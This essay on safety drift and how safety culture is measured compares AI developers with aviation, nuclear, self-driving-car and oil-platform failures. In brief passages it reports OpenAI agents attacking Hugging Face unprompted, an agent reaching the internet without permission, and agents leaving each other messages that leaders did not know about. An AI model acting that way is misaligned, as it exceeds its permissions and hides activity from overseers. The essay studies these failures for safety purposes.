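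Barkett and colleagues exaggerate the contrast when they say that the mechanisms appeared separately in the past but appear together at AI developers. NASA had a tight schedule, false comfort from earlier flights and senior officials who didn't know about the launch waivers, all at the same time. By contrast, Barkett and colleagues describe no production pressure in their account of Three Mile Island.

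The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Production pressure at AI developers is easy to document. OpenAI also had structural secrecy in July 2026, when the leaders who handled an outage did not know that agents had been leaving each other messages. But independent oversight of AI developers can hardly have eroded, because they never had a regulator like the FAA, and California has recently imposed more rules on them. Having no strong regulator may be worse than having a weakened one, but the MAX case provides little evidence about that problem.

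Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the full evidence of drift appears only after a disaster, and that resignations and rewritten policies also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They also acknowledge that they partly conflate companies and states, which face different incentives.

### Present harms and future ones

Kroll and colleagues use the same three disasters and add others, including the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The bank's risk department ran a test showing that rising interest rates could hurt the bank badly, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

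Kroll and colleagues nevertheless reject the idea of AI "as a disaster in itself" and the focus on hypothetical future inventions. They think both distract from the harm that existing systems cause. One American healthcare model, for example, selected patients for extra care using past spending to measure how ill they were. Black patients had spent less for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it.

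The two papers largely agree about how organisations fail, but disagree about what an AI developer's failure might lead to. The attack on Hugging Face weakens Kroll and colleagues' position, because nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack the company. But it also supports their view that accidents come from whole systems, not just faulty parts, since the models could do damage only because OpenAI's barriers and monitoring had gaps.

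### What the nuclear comparison is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many deal with weapons, rivalry between states or international agreements. A newer group covers domestic safety regulation, often together with regulation of aviation, medicines and finance. One proposal in that group would require AI developers to show that they are keeping certain risks below limits set in advance, as nuclear operators must.

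Hatz finds that researchers use the comparison to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to look for mistakes to avoid, and to make bold ideas respectable by pointing to old proposals. One such proposal, made by the United States in 1946, would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance.

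According to Hatz, none of these uses requires AI to closely resemble nuclear technology, and differences can be instructive. For example, inspectors can monitor uranium much more easily than software.

That is a good defence of the 43 works, but it doesn't help anyone predict an accident. A failed treaty can suggest what to avoid even if AI is nothing like uranium. But anyone who infers from NASA's disaster that OpenAI will have one is assuming that the two organisations are alike in whatever caused it.

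### Objections and replies

Barkett and colleagues chose cases that ended badly. Suppose 1% of firms with high-risk technology have a disaster in a given decade, and 90% of those firms had all four mechanisms beforehand. If 80% of the firms without a disaster had them too, finding the mechanisms in a firm raises its estimated risk only from 1% to about 1.1%. If 20% of the firms without a disaster had them, the estimated risk rises to about 4.3%. We can't learn which percentage is closer to the truth by studying only disasters.

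Barkett and colleagues reply that investigators open the files only after a disaster, and that their cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. This is a fair defence of their method, but the third premise still lacks support. Studies of many firms provide some of the missing evidence. Cohn and Wardlaw, Rose, and Caskey and Ozel mostly found that financial pressure was associated with changes of roughly 5% to 12% in injuries or accidents. Changes of that size are worrying, but far too small to make a disaster likely in an otherwise safe firm. The risk might be much higher in a firm with all four mechanisms, but nobody has measured their combined effect.

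It would be better to compare a disaster with similar cases that went well. Kroll and colleagues mention the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which checks the work that keeps submarines watertight. They describe the USS *Scorpion* as the only submarine under the programme to be lost, and say the Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. However, investigators never established why it sank.

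Another objection is that failures in AI are hard to recognise. An engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but when a model does something odd, it is often unclear whether this is a warning or normal behaviour. Barkett and colleagues think this increases the danger, because people can't correct failures they don't recognise. They may be right, but the comparison still suffers, because a firm can only drift from a standard that exists, and AI developers have few settled standards. The objection is weaker for agents. When OpenAI's staff found an agent on the internet without permission in May 2026, it had plainly broken a rule.

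Developers can also change software quickly. Regulators grounded the MAX for well over a year, whereas an AI developer can withdraw a model in an afternoon. But someone must first notice the problem, and OpenAI raised its security alert more than seven weeks after the first signs. A developer also cannot recall a model's weights once someone has stolen or published them. Quick changes can do harm too. In July 2024 a faulty update to a popular security program crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and finance. MCAS was also software, and Boeing made it more dangerous by changing it in 2016.

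The last objection is that AI developers already know about the danger. They employ large safety teams, and some of their leaders warn the public about catastrophe. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that NASA, Boeing and the nuclear regulator were less alert at a comparable stage, but reply that awareness isn't enough if the organisation stays the same. They admit that this is easier to say than to prove.

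Kroll and colleagues argue that a warning has little effect unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to act on it. Large internet companies do something like this for outages through a system called site reliability engineering, in which leaders decide in advance how much downtime a service may have. If a team exceeds the limit, delaying its next launch becomes acceptable, and leaders who want to override the limit must go through a deliberately difficult process. OpenAI's new rules for pausing a run follow the same principle. But an outage costs an internet company money straight away, so its leaders have a strong reason to respect the limit. Leaders have less reason to respect a limit when most of the harm would fall on other people.

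### Why flying became safer as traffic grew

Aviation is the best counterexample to the third premise. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Meanwhile, the number of passengers airlines carried each year rose from about 310 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019. At the 1968–77 rate, about 13,000 of the passengers in 2019 would have died, compared with about 330 at the 2018–22 rate.

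Reason wrote in 1998 that the rate of fatal accidents had barely changed in 25 years. He counted accidents per departure, whereas Barnett and Reig Torra's measure also improves when more people survive an accident. Most of the improvement came after he wrote. By their figures, the risk in 1988–97 was about ten times as high as in 2018–22.

Airlines competed fiercely throughout this period, and several went bankrupt. Better engines, flight simulators and devices that warn pilots about nearby terrain and other aircraft helped make flying safer. So did a system for learning from failure, in which investigators independent of the airlines and the FAA publish their findings and pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially. Thousands of aircraft share a design, so a lesson from one crash can protect all of them. Regulators can also ground a whole fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

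The aviation industry had good commercial reasons to cooperate, because one airline's crash can frighten passengers away from the others. Kroll and colleagues say that aviation changed when companies recognised that their survival depended on safety. They find this recognition patchy at best among technology companies.

Passenger traffic also grew fairly slowly. The figures work out to about 5.5% a year, a rate that doubles traffic every 13 years and leaves time to train pilots and mechanics. ValuJet and Anthropic both grew far faster.

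Commercial pressure therefore doesn't make disaster inevitable. The third premise still holds in a weaker form: pressure is dangerous where outsiders can't stop unsafe work and firms don't learn from each other's failures. AI developers have started to publish accounts of their incidents, but they replace their models so often that a lesson about one may not apply to the next. People also died in the crashes that aviation learned from, 583 of them in the worst one. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might leave no chance to recover, or be too obscure for anyone to learn from.

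### Uber's test car

Companies that build self-driving cars resemble AI developers more closely than NASA did. They are young, rely on machine learning, and compete to bring a new product to market while its behaviour is still hard to predict.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. As a result, it never correctly predicted her path.

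The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if this would make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber switched this off during tests because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. The last safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone.

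The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision had contributed, and blamed both on an inadequate safety culture. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the actions of the operator and the software "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. It rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators, although it had caught 18 of them using their phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

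Uber used to put two people in each test car. In autumn 2017 it cut the number to one, which allowed it to run more cars. This change is the clearest link between expansion and the crash, because a second person would probably have noticed the pedestrian or seen that the driver was using a phone.

The evidence about deadlines is weaker. Business Insider, citing employees and documents, reported that Uber turned off emergency braking partly because staff wanted to impress the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for around April. Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride* also cites a New York Times report that the cars were struggling to meet internal goals and that some employees worried about the move to one operator. The NTSB gives technical reasons for the braking decisions. Both accounts could be true, since braking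 for false alarms makes a ride unpleasant.

Uber's executives had also received a warning. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit, emailed them that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that some operators seemed poorly trained (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). Structural secrecy can't explain why they didn't act, because the email had reached the right people, though they had little time to respond. Oversight had not eroded either, since Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing self-driving cars.

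By September 2018 Uber had software that, in a simulation of the fatal crash, began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber had also found a way to keep Volvo's braking system switched on. It could evidently fix these faults within months, but it did so only after the crash.

The Hugging Face incident resembles this crash more than it resembles *Challenger*. Both Uber and OpenAI were running tests, had removed protections that ordinary customers had, and weren't using their monitoring tools properly. Kroll and colleagues add that people are generally poor at supervising automation, because their attention fades when they have nothing to do. Prosecutors charged Uber's operator with negligent homicide, although Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly.

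### What Cruise told its regulators

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) while pulling over, because its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. An engineering firm hired to investigate thought that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but would not have driven on without checking.

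The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what happened next, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the next day. Cruise's staff decided to play a video without explaining what it showed. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise also kept showing journalists a clip that stopped before its car reached the woman.

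Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco, and its executives were preoccupied with false news reports that its car had caused the accident. One executive wrote that "we are under siege". The investigators found no proof that anyone meant to mislead officials, but Cruise and General Motors had hired them, and they did not interview the regulators. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

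Quinn Emanuel did not examine how Cruise made its cars safe, so its report can't show whether rapid expansion contributed to the accident. The report is better evidence that a company under pressure may tell its regulator too little. Cruise said that this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. That record offers little reassurance, because even if nobody had died in those miles, the death rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as 60 per 100 million miles, nearly 50 times the American average.

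California suspended Cruise's driverless permit 22 days after the accident. Cruise then lost most of its senior leaders and cut about a quarter of its staff, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise also faced a possible fine of $1.5 million and had offered to pay $75,000. Even the larger sum was minor compared with the loss of the permit. An AI developer that withheld similar facts might be fined, but it does not need a permit to keep selling its models.

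Uber and Cruise were also chosen as cases because something went wrong. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, competed in the same market. Its researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had roughly 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, four years before Cruise and six before Uber's unit. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, a lead like that allows a company to be careful.

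## Questionnaires and whether they predict accidents

A company that has too few accidents to learn from can ask its staff how safe the work is. In 1980 Dov Zohar asked workers at 20 Israeli factories to respond to 40 statements about safety. Workers in the same factory tended to agree with each other. Safety inspectors rated the safety programmes at higher-scoring factories as more effective. Workers' views of their managers were among the strongest influences on a factory's score.

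This was a promising start, but Zohar compared the scores with inspectors' opinions rather than with accidents. A tidy factory with a busy safety committee might impress both workers and inspectors without having fewer accidents.

### Writing the statements and grouping them

Most later questionnaires work similarly. Employees typically mark each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements would suit any workplace, such as "Safety is given a high priority by management". Others are specific to one industry. *Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018) quotes one written for truck drivers: "Company management cares more about on-time delivery than my safety". Agreeing with that is a bad sign, so researchers reverse the score, and a 5 becomes a 1.

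Forty separate results are hard to use, so researchers look for statements that people answer in similar ways. They start by calculating the correlation between each pair of statements, which runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if people who score high on one statement tend to score high on the other, and zero if the answers have no such relationship.

Suppose the bus company asks its mechanics to rate two statements about managers and two about having enough time. Ratings within each pair correlate at 0.6, but ratings from different pairs correlate at only 0.1. The mechanics probably have two opinions, one about managers and one about time. Factor analysis looks for such underlying opinions, or factors. In the simplest version, each rating equals λ*F* + *e*, where *F* is the underlying opinion, λ (the "loading") is how strongly the statement reflects it, and *e* is everything else. On a standard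 scale, ratings of two statements with loadings of 0.8 and 0.75 on the same factor should correlate at 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. Software searches for the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations at once.

The researcher still has to decide how many factors to keep and what to call them. *A Model for Promoting Occupational Safety and Health in Taiwan's Hospitals* lists Zohar's eight, which included managers' attitudes, training, the pace of work and whether safe conduct helped people win promotion. Later researchers proposed two, three or seven. da Silva, Bornia and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Safety Climate in Industrial Settings*, reviewed 27 studies and found questionnaires with 7 to 81 statements and 3 to 11 factors. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, suggest that many such differences may come from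 how researchers wrote the statements and chose the people to ask. They would call a factor important only if it predicts how safely people work.

Researchers also check reliability, usually with Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently people answer a set of statements. For *k* statements with an average correlation of *r*, its standardised form is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Researchers often accept a questionnaire if its Cronbach's alpha is above about 0.7, but a questionnaire can pass this threshold while measuring two unrelated things. Suppose it has five statements about managers and five about the canteen, and the statements correlate at 0.6 within each set and not at all between sets. The average correlation is about 0.27, and alpha is 0.78.

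The remedy is to confirm the factors, ideally with a new group of people, and then calculate alpha for each factor. da Silva and colleagues found that a substantial share of studies interpreted alpha without confirming the factors. Few of the studies tested whether the scores predicted anything.

### When an average describes nobody

A depot's average score might describe an opinion that its mechanics share, or it might just be the midpoint of an argument. To tell these apart, researchers often use an agreement index:

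r_wg = 1 − *s*²/σ²

Here *s*² is the variance of the answers within the group, and σ² is the variance expected if people answered at random. On a five-point scale, with each answer equally likely, σ² is 2. If the observed variance is 0.5, r_wg is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. A common minimum for r_wg is 0.70, which allows a variance of up to 0.6.

This minimum is easier to reach than it looks, because σ² is calculated as if people use the whole scale. If politeness keeps everyone from choosing 1 or 2, random answers among 3, 4 and 5 have a variance of only 0.67. The same observed variance of 0.5 then gives an r_wg of 0.25, which is very little agreement.

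A high r_wg can also hide a small group with a serious complaint. Suppose 90 of a firm's 100 employees each rate its safety climate 4.5, and the ten who run its safety tests each rate it 2.0. The average is 4.25, which looks excellent. The variance is about 0.56 and r_wg is 0.72, so the firm also passes the agreement test, even though the people who know most about its safety tests think something is badly wrong.

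Differences like this are common inside companies. Zohar (2000, *A group-level model of safety climate*) studied 53 work groups at one manufacturer and found that people agreed within groups but groups differed from each other. Zohar and Luria (2005, *Multilevel model of safety climate*) attributed such differences to supervisors' discretion. They also found that the company's overall climate affected how safely people behaved only through the climate in their own group. A firm should therefore look at each group's score, especially if the group does safety work.

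### How strongly climate and injuries go together

The meta-analysis *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 90 studies of safety at work. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), also a meta-analysis, separated studies that counted injuries before the survey from those that counted them afterwards. The newer analysis by Jiang and colleagues covers 120 samples of individual employees, 47 of which had data on accidents and injuries.

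| Meta-analysis | Level and timing | Correlation with accidents or injuries | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Individuals, mostly surveyed once | −0.14 | 27,639 people |
| Christian and colleagues | Groups, mostly surveyed once | −0.39 | 421 groups |
| Beus and colleagues | Individuals, injuries first | −0.16 | 16,011 people |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups, injuries first | −0.29 | 251 groups |
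| Beus and colleagues | Groups, survey first | −0.24 | 448 groups |
| Jiang and colleagues | Individuals, either order | −0.14 | 29,003 people |

The correlations are negative because a better climate goes with fewer injuries, and they are fairly weak. Suppose the bus company ranks its depots by survey score and later by injuries, and both measures follow a bell curve. With a correlation of −0.24, a depot in the bottom half of the survey has about a 58% chance of being in the worse half for injuries, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. With −0.39, the chance is about 63%. This is useful for deciding which depot to visit first, but it doesn't justify closing a depot or leaving one uninspected.

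Questionnaires probably predict accidents better for groups than for individuals partly because luck matters less in a group. A careless mechanic may go years without an injury, but a depot with 50 careless mechanics probably won't. Beus and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the difference, though they think shared opinions matter more.

The choice of statements also affects the result. Among studies that counted injuries before giving the questionnaire, Beus and colleagues found stronger correlations when the questionnaire included things that aren't part of safety climate, most often how dangerous the job is. A firefighter can call the work dangerous without criticising the fire brigade. Such statements help to identify dangerous jobs, but they make climate look more closely linked to injuries than it is. Among the statements that do measure climate, those about managers'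 commitment to safety had the most dependable link with later injuries, with a correlation of −0.30.

Statements about production pressure also look useful. Christian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between work pressure and accidents at the group level, though they had data on only 103 groups. Morrow (2009) surveyed American rail workers about three aspects of safety climate. Of the three, the tension between getting work done and doing it safely had the strongest link with how safely the workers said they behaved.

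Questionnaires written for one industry aren't clearly better than general ones at predicting accidents. Jiang and colleagues found that industry-specific questionnaires predicted safe behaviour slightly better, but general ones were better at predicting errors and near misses. For accidents and injuries, the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the industry's risk and the timing of the survey.

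### Does climate predict injuries, or do injuries predict climate?

If a mechanic loses a finger in March, the depot will probably score low on its safety survey in April. That score reflects an accident managers already know about. A survey can give warning only if its scores predict later accidents.

Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted a group's later climate slightly better than climate predicted its later injuries, with correlations of −0.29 and −0.24. They call the gap very small, and with so few groups it could easily be due to chance. The link from climate to later injuries also varied a lot between studies. They estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.65 and 0.18 in most settings, so in some workplaces the survey may not predict injuries at all.

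The evidence for individuals is more discouraging. Jiang and colleagues found that correlations between climate and accidents or injuries were about 0.13 closer to zero when researchers measured climate first. That difference is nearly as large as the average correlation itself, so a person's answers may barely predict whether they will get hurt. An earlier meta-analysis, by Clarke in 2006, found a stronger link when the survey came first, but it included only six such studies and mixed individuals with groups.

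Surveying staff before counting injuries doesn't prove that safety climate causes injuries. A depot with a slippery floor will have falls both before and after the survey, and its staff will complain about safety when surveyed. Survey scores would correlate with both sets of falls even if the depot's managers were excellent. A better test is whether the survey improves a forecast that already uses the depot's past injuries.

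Surveys also go out of date. Beus and colleagues found that the link between survey scores and later injuries weakened as researchers counted injuries over a longer period. This is a particular problem for fast-growing firms. If a firm has doubled its staff since last year's survey, at least half of its current employees never took the survey.

### Fires and leaks at 62 chemical sites

Most of these studies count ordinary injuries, which are a poor guide to explosions. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, studied events closer to the accidents that matter most in high-risk technology. At a multinational manufacturer that handles hazardous chemicals, 7,728 employees responded to 12 statements, a few of them taken from earlier surveys such as one of BP's American refineries. The researchers compared the answers with each site's fires, leaks and property damage in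 the year before the survey and the year after.

The best predictor was whether employees thought the housekeeping was good. Sites where they did had fewer moderately serious leaks and other environmental incidents the next year (a correlation of −0.42), and fewer small fires. Sites where people thought problems were fixed promptly also had fewer leaks. Responses to a statement about whether operators could take corrective action, including shutting down, when safety devices failed had almost no correlation with environmental incidents.

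Payne and colleagues calculated 96 correlations for environmental incidents alone, and seven were statistically significant. About five would be significant by chance even if none of the measures were related to incidents. The housekeeping result is strong enough that it is probably real, but the others are doubtful. Perhaps employees can judge housekeeping well because they see it every day, whereas few of them have ever had to shut down a plant.

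Even this study could not test whether the survey predicts disasters. Events in the company's most serious category, which included property damage above $150,000, were so rare that Payne and colleagues had to leave them out.

### Snorre Alpha

In 2004 the Norwegian oil company Statoil lost control of a well on its Snorre A (Snorre Alpha) platform. Gas surrounded the platform but did not ignite. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) describe how most of the crew left by helicopter while about 35 people stayed behind to regain control. They broke safety rules by turning the main power back on, and tried several times to pump heavy drilling mud into the well before they stopped the gas.

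Workers on the platform had answered a safety-culture survey in 2003, the year before the blowout. Antonsen (2009), in *Assessing safety culture*, compared its results with the reports of two investigations into the blowout. The survey results were broadly favourable and gave little reason to expect such an accident, but the investigators found serious failings.

The workers may have answered honestly. A survey can collect only what respondents know, and a platform's cook or crane mechanic may know nothing about the plan for a particular well. People also judge their workplace by what they are used to. If a crew has gradually accepted departures from procedure, as NASA's engineers accepted O-ring damage, its members may sincerely report that they follow the rules. Wackers and Coeckelbergh blame a culture of "business performance optimization" that had extended to safety-critical work, and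 employees may also see that as normal.

But the investigators knew that the well had blown out. If they had spent months examining a platform with no accident, they might have found plenty wrong there as well. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of the Norwegian petroleum industry, warns that blaming "culture" can make investigators stop looking for causes too soon. The crew at Snorre saved the platform partly by breaking rules, yet the study suggests that such reports may have encouraged companies to concentrate on making people obey them.

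The Snorre platform shows that a firm can get a good survey result and come close to a catastrophe the following year, but one case isn't enough to tell how often surveys fail.

### Frightened staff, missing answers and managers' bonuses

Some questionnaires ask directly about fear of speaking up. Prevent's *Survey on safety culture* includes the statement "I can point out failures in safety without risking negative consequences". Someone who strongly disagrees has a good reason not to say so. Anonymity helps, but less in a small team. If a firm publishes a separate score for its ten safety testers, their manager may be able to guess who gave the lowest marks. An outside organisation could collect the answers and report the testers' concerns without giving the manager a breakdown.

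Fear also distorts the injury records that researchers use to check the surveys. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 federal audit suggesting that American employees may leave up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear discipline. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* cites research linking a poor safety climate to more under-reporting. Suppose one depot has 10 injuries and reports eight, while another, where people are afraid, has 20 and also reports eight. The survey may correctly rank the second depot lower, but the records will make the survey look wrong. The true link between climate and injuries could therefore be stronger than the meta-analyses suggest.

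Low response rates are another problem. About 51% of the employees whom Payne and colleagues invited took part. If half of a firm's staff answer and their average is 4.0 on a scale of 1 to 5, the average for everyone could be anywhere from 2.5 to 4.5. The real range is surely narrower, but it's hard to know which way the error goes. Overworked people may have no time for a survey, and people with a grievance may be especially keen to answer. A firm can at least check whether the teams with the most overtime or turnover also have the lowest response rates.

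Paying managers for good survey scores makes all of this worse. To raise the average score of a 100-person depot by 0.2, a manager needs 20 people to move up by one point. She could hire another mechanic and fix the broken work stand, but it would be cheaper to call a meeting the week before the survey and mention how much head office cares about the results. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that some managers will choose the meeting. The closest evidence is on injury reporting, where the audit that Beus and colleagues cite found that employees also kept quiet about injuries to avoid losing incentives. A firm that wants honest answers should keep the scores out of managers' bonuses. It could instead pay managers for fixing the problems that the survey reveals, provided someone else checks the repairs.

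## How the nuclear industry assesses safety culture

Nuclear plants also survey their staff, but they don't rely on the answers alone. In the United States, each plant assesses its own safety culture, and both people from other plants and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspect it. The visits from other plants began after the accident at Three Mile Island.

### The warning that never reached Three Mile Island

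On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor, and the operators there had also shut off the emergency pumps. That accident was less serious because the reactor was running at only 9% power and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had made both reactors, urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but his warning never reached Three Mile Island.

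A presidential commission told the industry to set its own standards and make sure plants met them. An NRC inquiry concluded that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management rather than hardware. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which shares lessons among plants and sends teams to inspect them.

### How a plant assesses itself

Workers at a nuclear plant file thousands of problem reports a year, on anything from a missing label to a failed pump. Managers can sort these reports under ten traits of a healthy safety culture, such as a questioning attitude, that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the industry have agreed on. They can then compare the reports with surveys, interviews and complaints. Suppose 30 reports in three months describe technicians skipping a step. If 25 of them involve one crew, managers should probably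 talk to its supervisor. If they involve every crew, the schedule may not leave enough time for the step.

A plant's own staff know it well and can act quickly. Carroll's *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* describes a department that used a survey to start its own inquiry into an apparent problem with its safety culture. But a survey can miss differences that matter. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study, reports that at one plant, a scale designed to measure safety culture did not distinguish between groups that researchers expected to differ.

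The main drawback of self-assessment is that managers are judging their own decisions, and any repairs come out of their own budgets.

### Visits from other plants

INPO visits each American plant about every two years. A team of around 20 people, some borrowed from other plants, typically spends two weeks there. They watch operators handle a simulated emergency, follow maintenance crews, read problem reports and interview staff. They compare the plant with the best in the industry, a higher standard than the law requires. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

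INPO can't close a plant, so it puts pressure on the people who run it. It discusses the results with the plant's chief executive and tells the other chief executives the grades at a private meeting. A poor grade can also cost money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own, considers the grades when it sets premiums. The insurer provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020).

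The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded in 1989 after Chernobyl, organises similar reviews around the world. It also helps operators learn from plants in other countries. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a programme, managed by WANO's Atlanta centre, in which nuclear organisations from 12 countries or provinces exchanged information with American plants.

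### What everyone missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, where a valve had stuck in 1977 without serious consequences, found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Operators add boric acid to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. Some of this water had been leaking through a cracked nozzle for years, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches (15 cm) of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three eighths of an inch (1 cm) thick, which was not designed for the purpose, still held back the water, at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

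The plant's staff had plenty of warning. In 2000 workers photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. Air filters that normally lasted about a month were clogging with rust and boric acid every day or two.

In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March. It told the NRC that earlier inspections had found no leaking nozzles, and it calculated that the risk of waiting was small. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, then agreed to a compromise date of 16 February. The agency's inspector general later found that the NRC had made this decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown.

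FirstEnergy's account of the earlier inspections was false. Hardened acid had covered part of the lid, so nobody could have seen whether all the nozzles were sound. In 2006 the company admitted that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

The hole had been growing for years, so the extra seven weeks probably made little difference. It is more worrying that all three kinds of assessment were going on during those years. The plant's managers knew about the deposits and the filters but treated them as separate maintenance chores. The NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, and its checks on whether staff felt free to raise concerns did not find the problems there, as McKenna recounts in *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (2023). INPO's teams visited every plant regularly, so they had almost certainly been to Davis-Besse while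 the acid was doing the damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, lists Davis-Besse in *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) among the plants that had severe safety problems because managers ignored workers or even retaliated against them.

Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. Before it could restart, FirstEnergy had to replace the lid, fix other safety equipment and convince a special NRC panel that the plant would now put safety first. The company replaced many senior managers and hired outside specialists to assess the plant's safety culture. When the NRC allowed the restart in March 2004, it also ordered independent assessments every year for five years. These covered safety culture, operations, engineering and how well the plant corrected its problems.

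### How the NRC judges safety culture without a survey

Davis-Besse led the NRC to pay more attention to safety culture, but in 2004 its commissioners rejected both a regulation on safety culture and a regular inspection of it. They also told their staff to rely on inspectors' observations instead of surveying plant workers. A 2011 policy statement encouraged a good safety culture, but Lochbaum (2014) complained in *NRC and Safety Culture* that it did not require one. The NRC can, however, enforce a ban on punishing employees who raise safety concerns.

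When an inspector finds a significant mistake, the NRC rates it green, white, yellow or red, with green the least serious. The inspector can also tag it with an underlying cause, which until recently came from a list of 23. The ratings, along with indicators such as unplanned shutdowns, determine how closely the NRC watches the plant.

| Category | What put a plant there before 2026 | What the NRC did about safety culture |
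|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing worse than green | Tagged findings with their causes |
| 2 | One or two whites | Checked that the plant had considered culture as a cause |
| 3 | Three whites or one yellow | Could do its own assessment if the plant's looked weak |
| 4 | Several yellows or one red | Reviewed an outside assessment, then did its own |

A plant in a fifth category has to shut down.

In McKenna's review of 2007 to 2021, 42% of category 1 plants with at least 14 "human performance" tags in a year moved to a worse category the next year, compared with 18% of the other category 1 plants. Inspectors tagged about 80% of all green findings, so the number of tags mostly reflects the number of findings. This makes the difference weaker evidence than it looks that the tags give early warning of a poor safety culture, because plants with many small problems may tend to have bigger ones later,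 whatever their culture.

The review called the method highly effective for category 4 plants. Only five plants had received the full NRC assessment since 2006, and none of them had fallen back into category 3 or 4. However, two of the five, Fort Calhoun and Pilgrim, had closed permanently by 2019, and a plant at its worst is likely to improve even without the assessment.

The NRC did less well at the stage when a warning would be most useful. Two plants entered category 3 in 2008, and inspectors accepted the plants' own explanations of their cultural weaknesses. By 2011 one was in category 4, and the other was under the NRC's special oversight for troubled plants that have shut down. In a more encouraging case, the NRC asked a plant to investigate its radiation protection department. Managers found that staff there were afraid to speak up, and fixed the problem before the department's work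 got worse.

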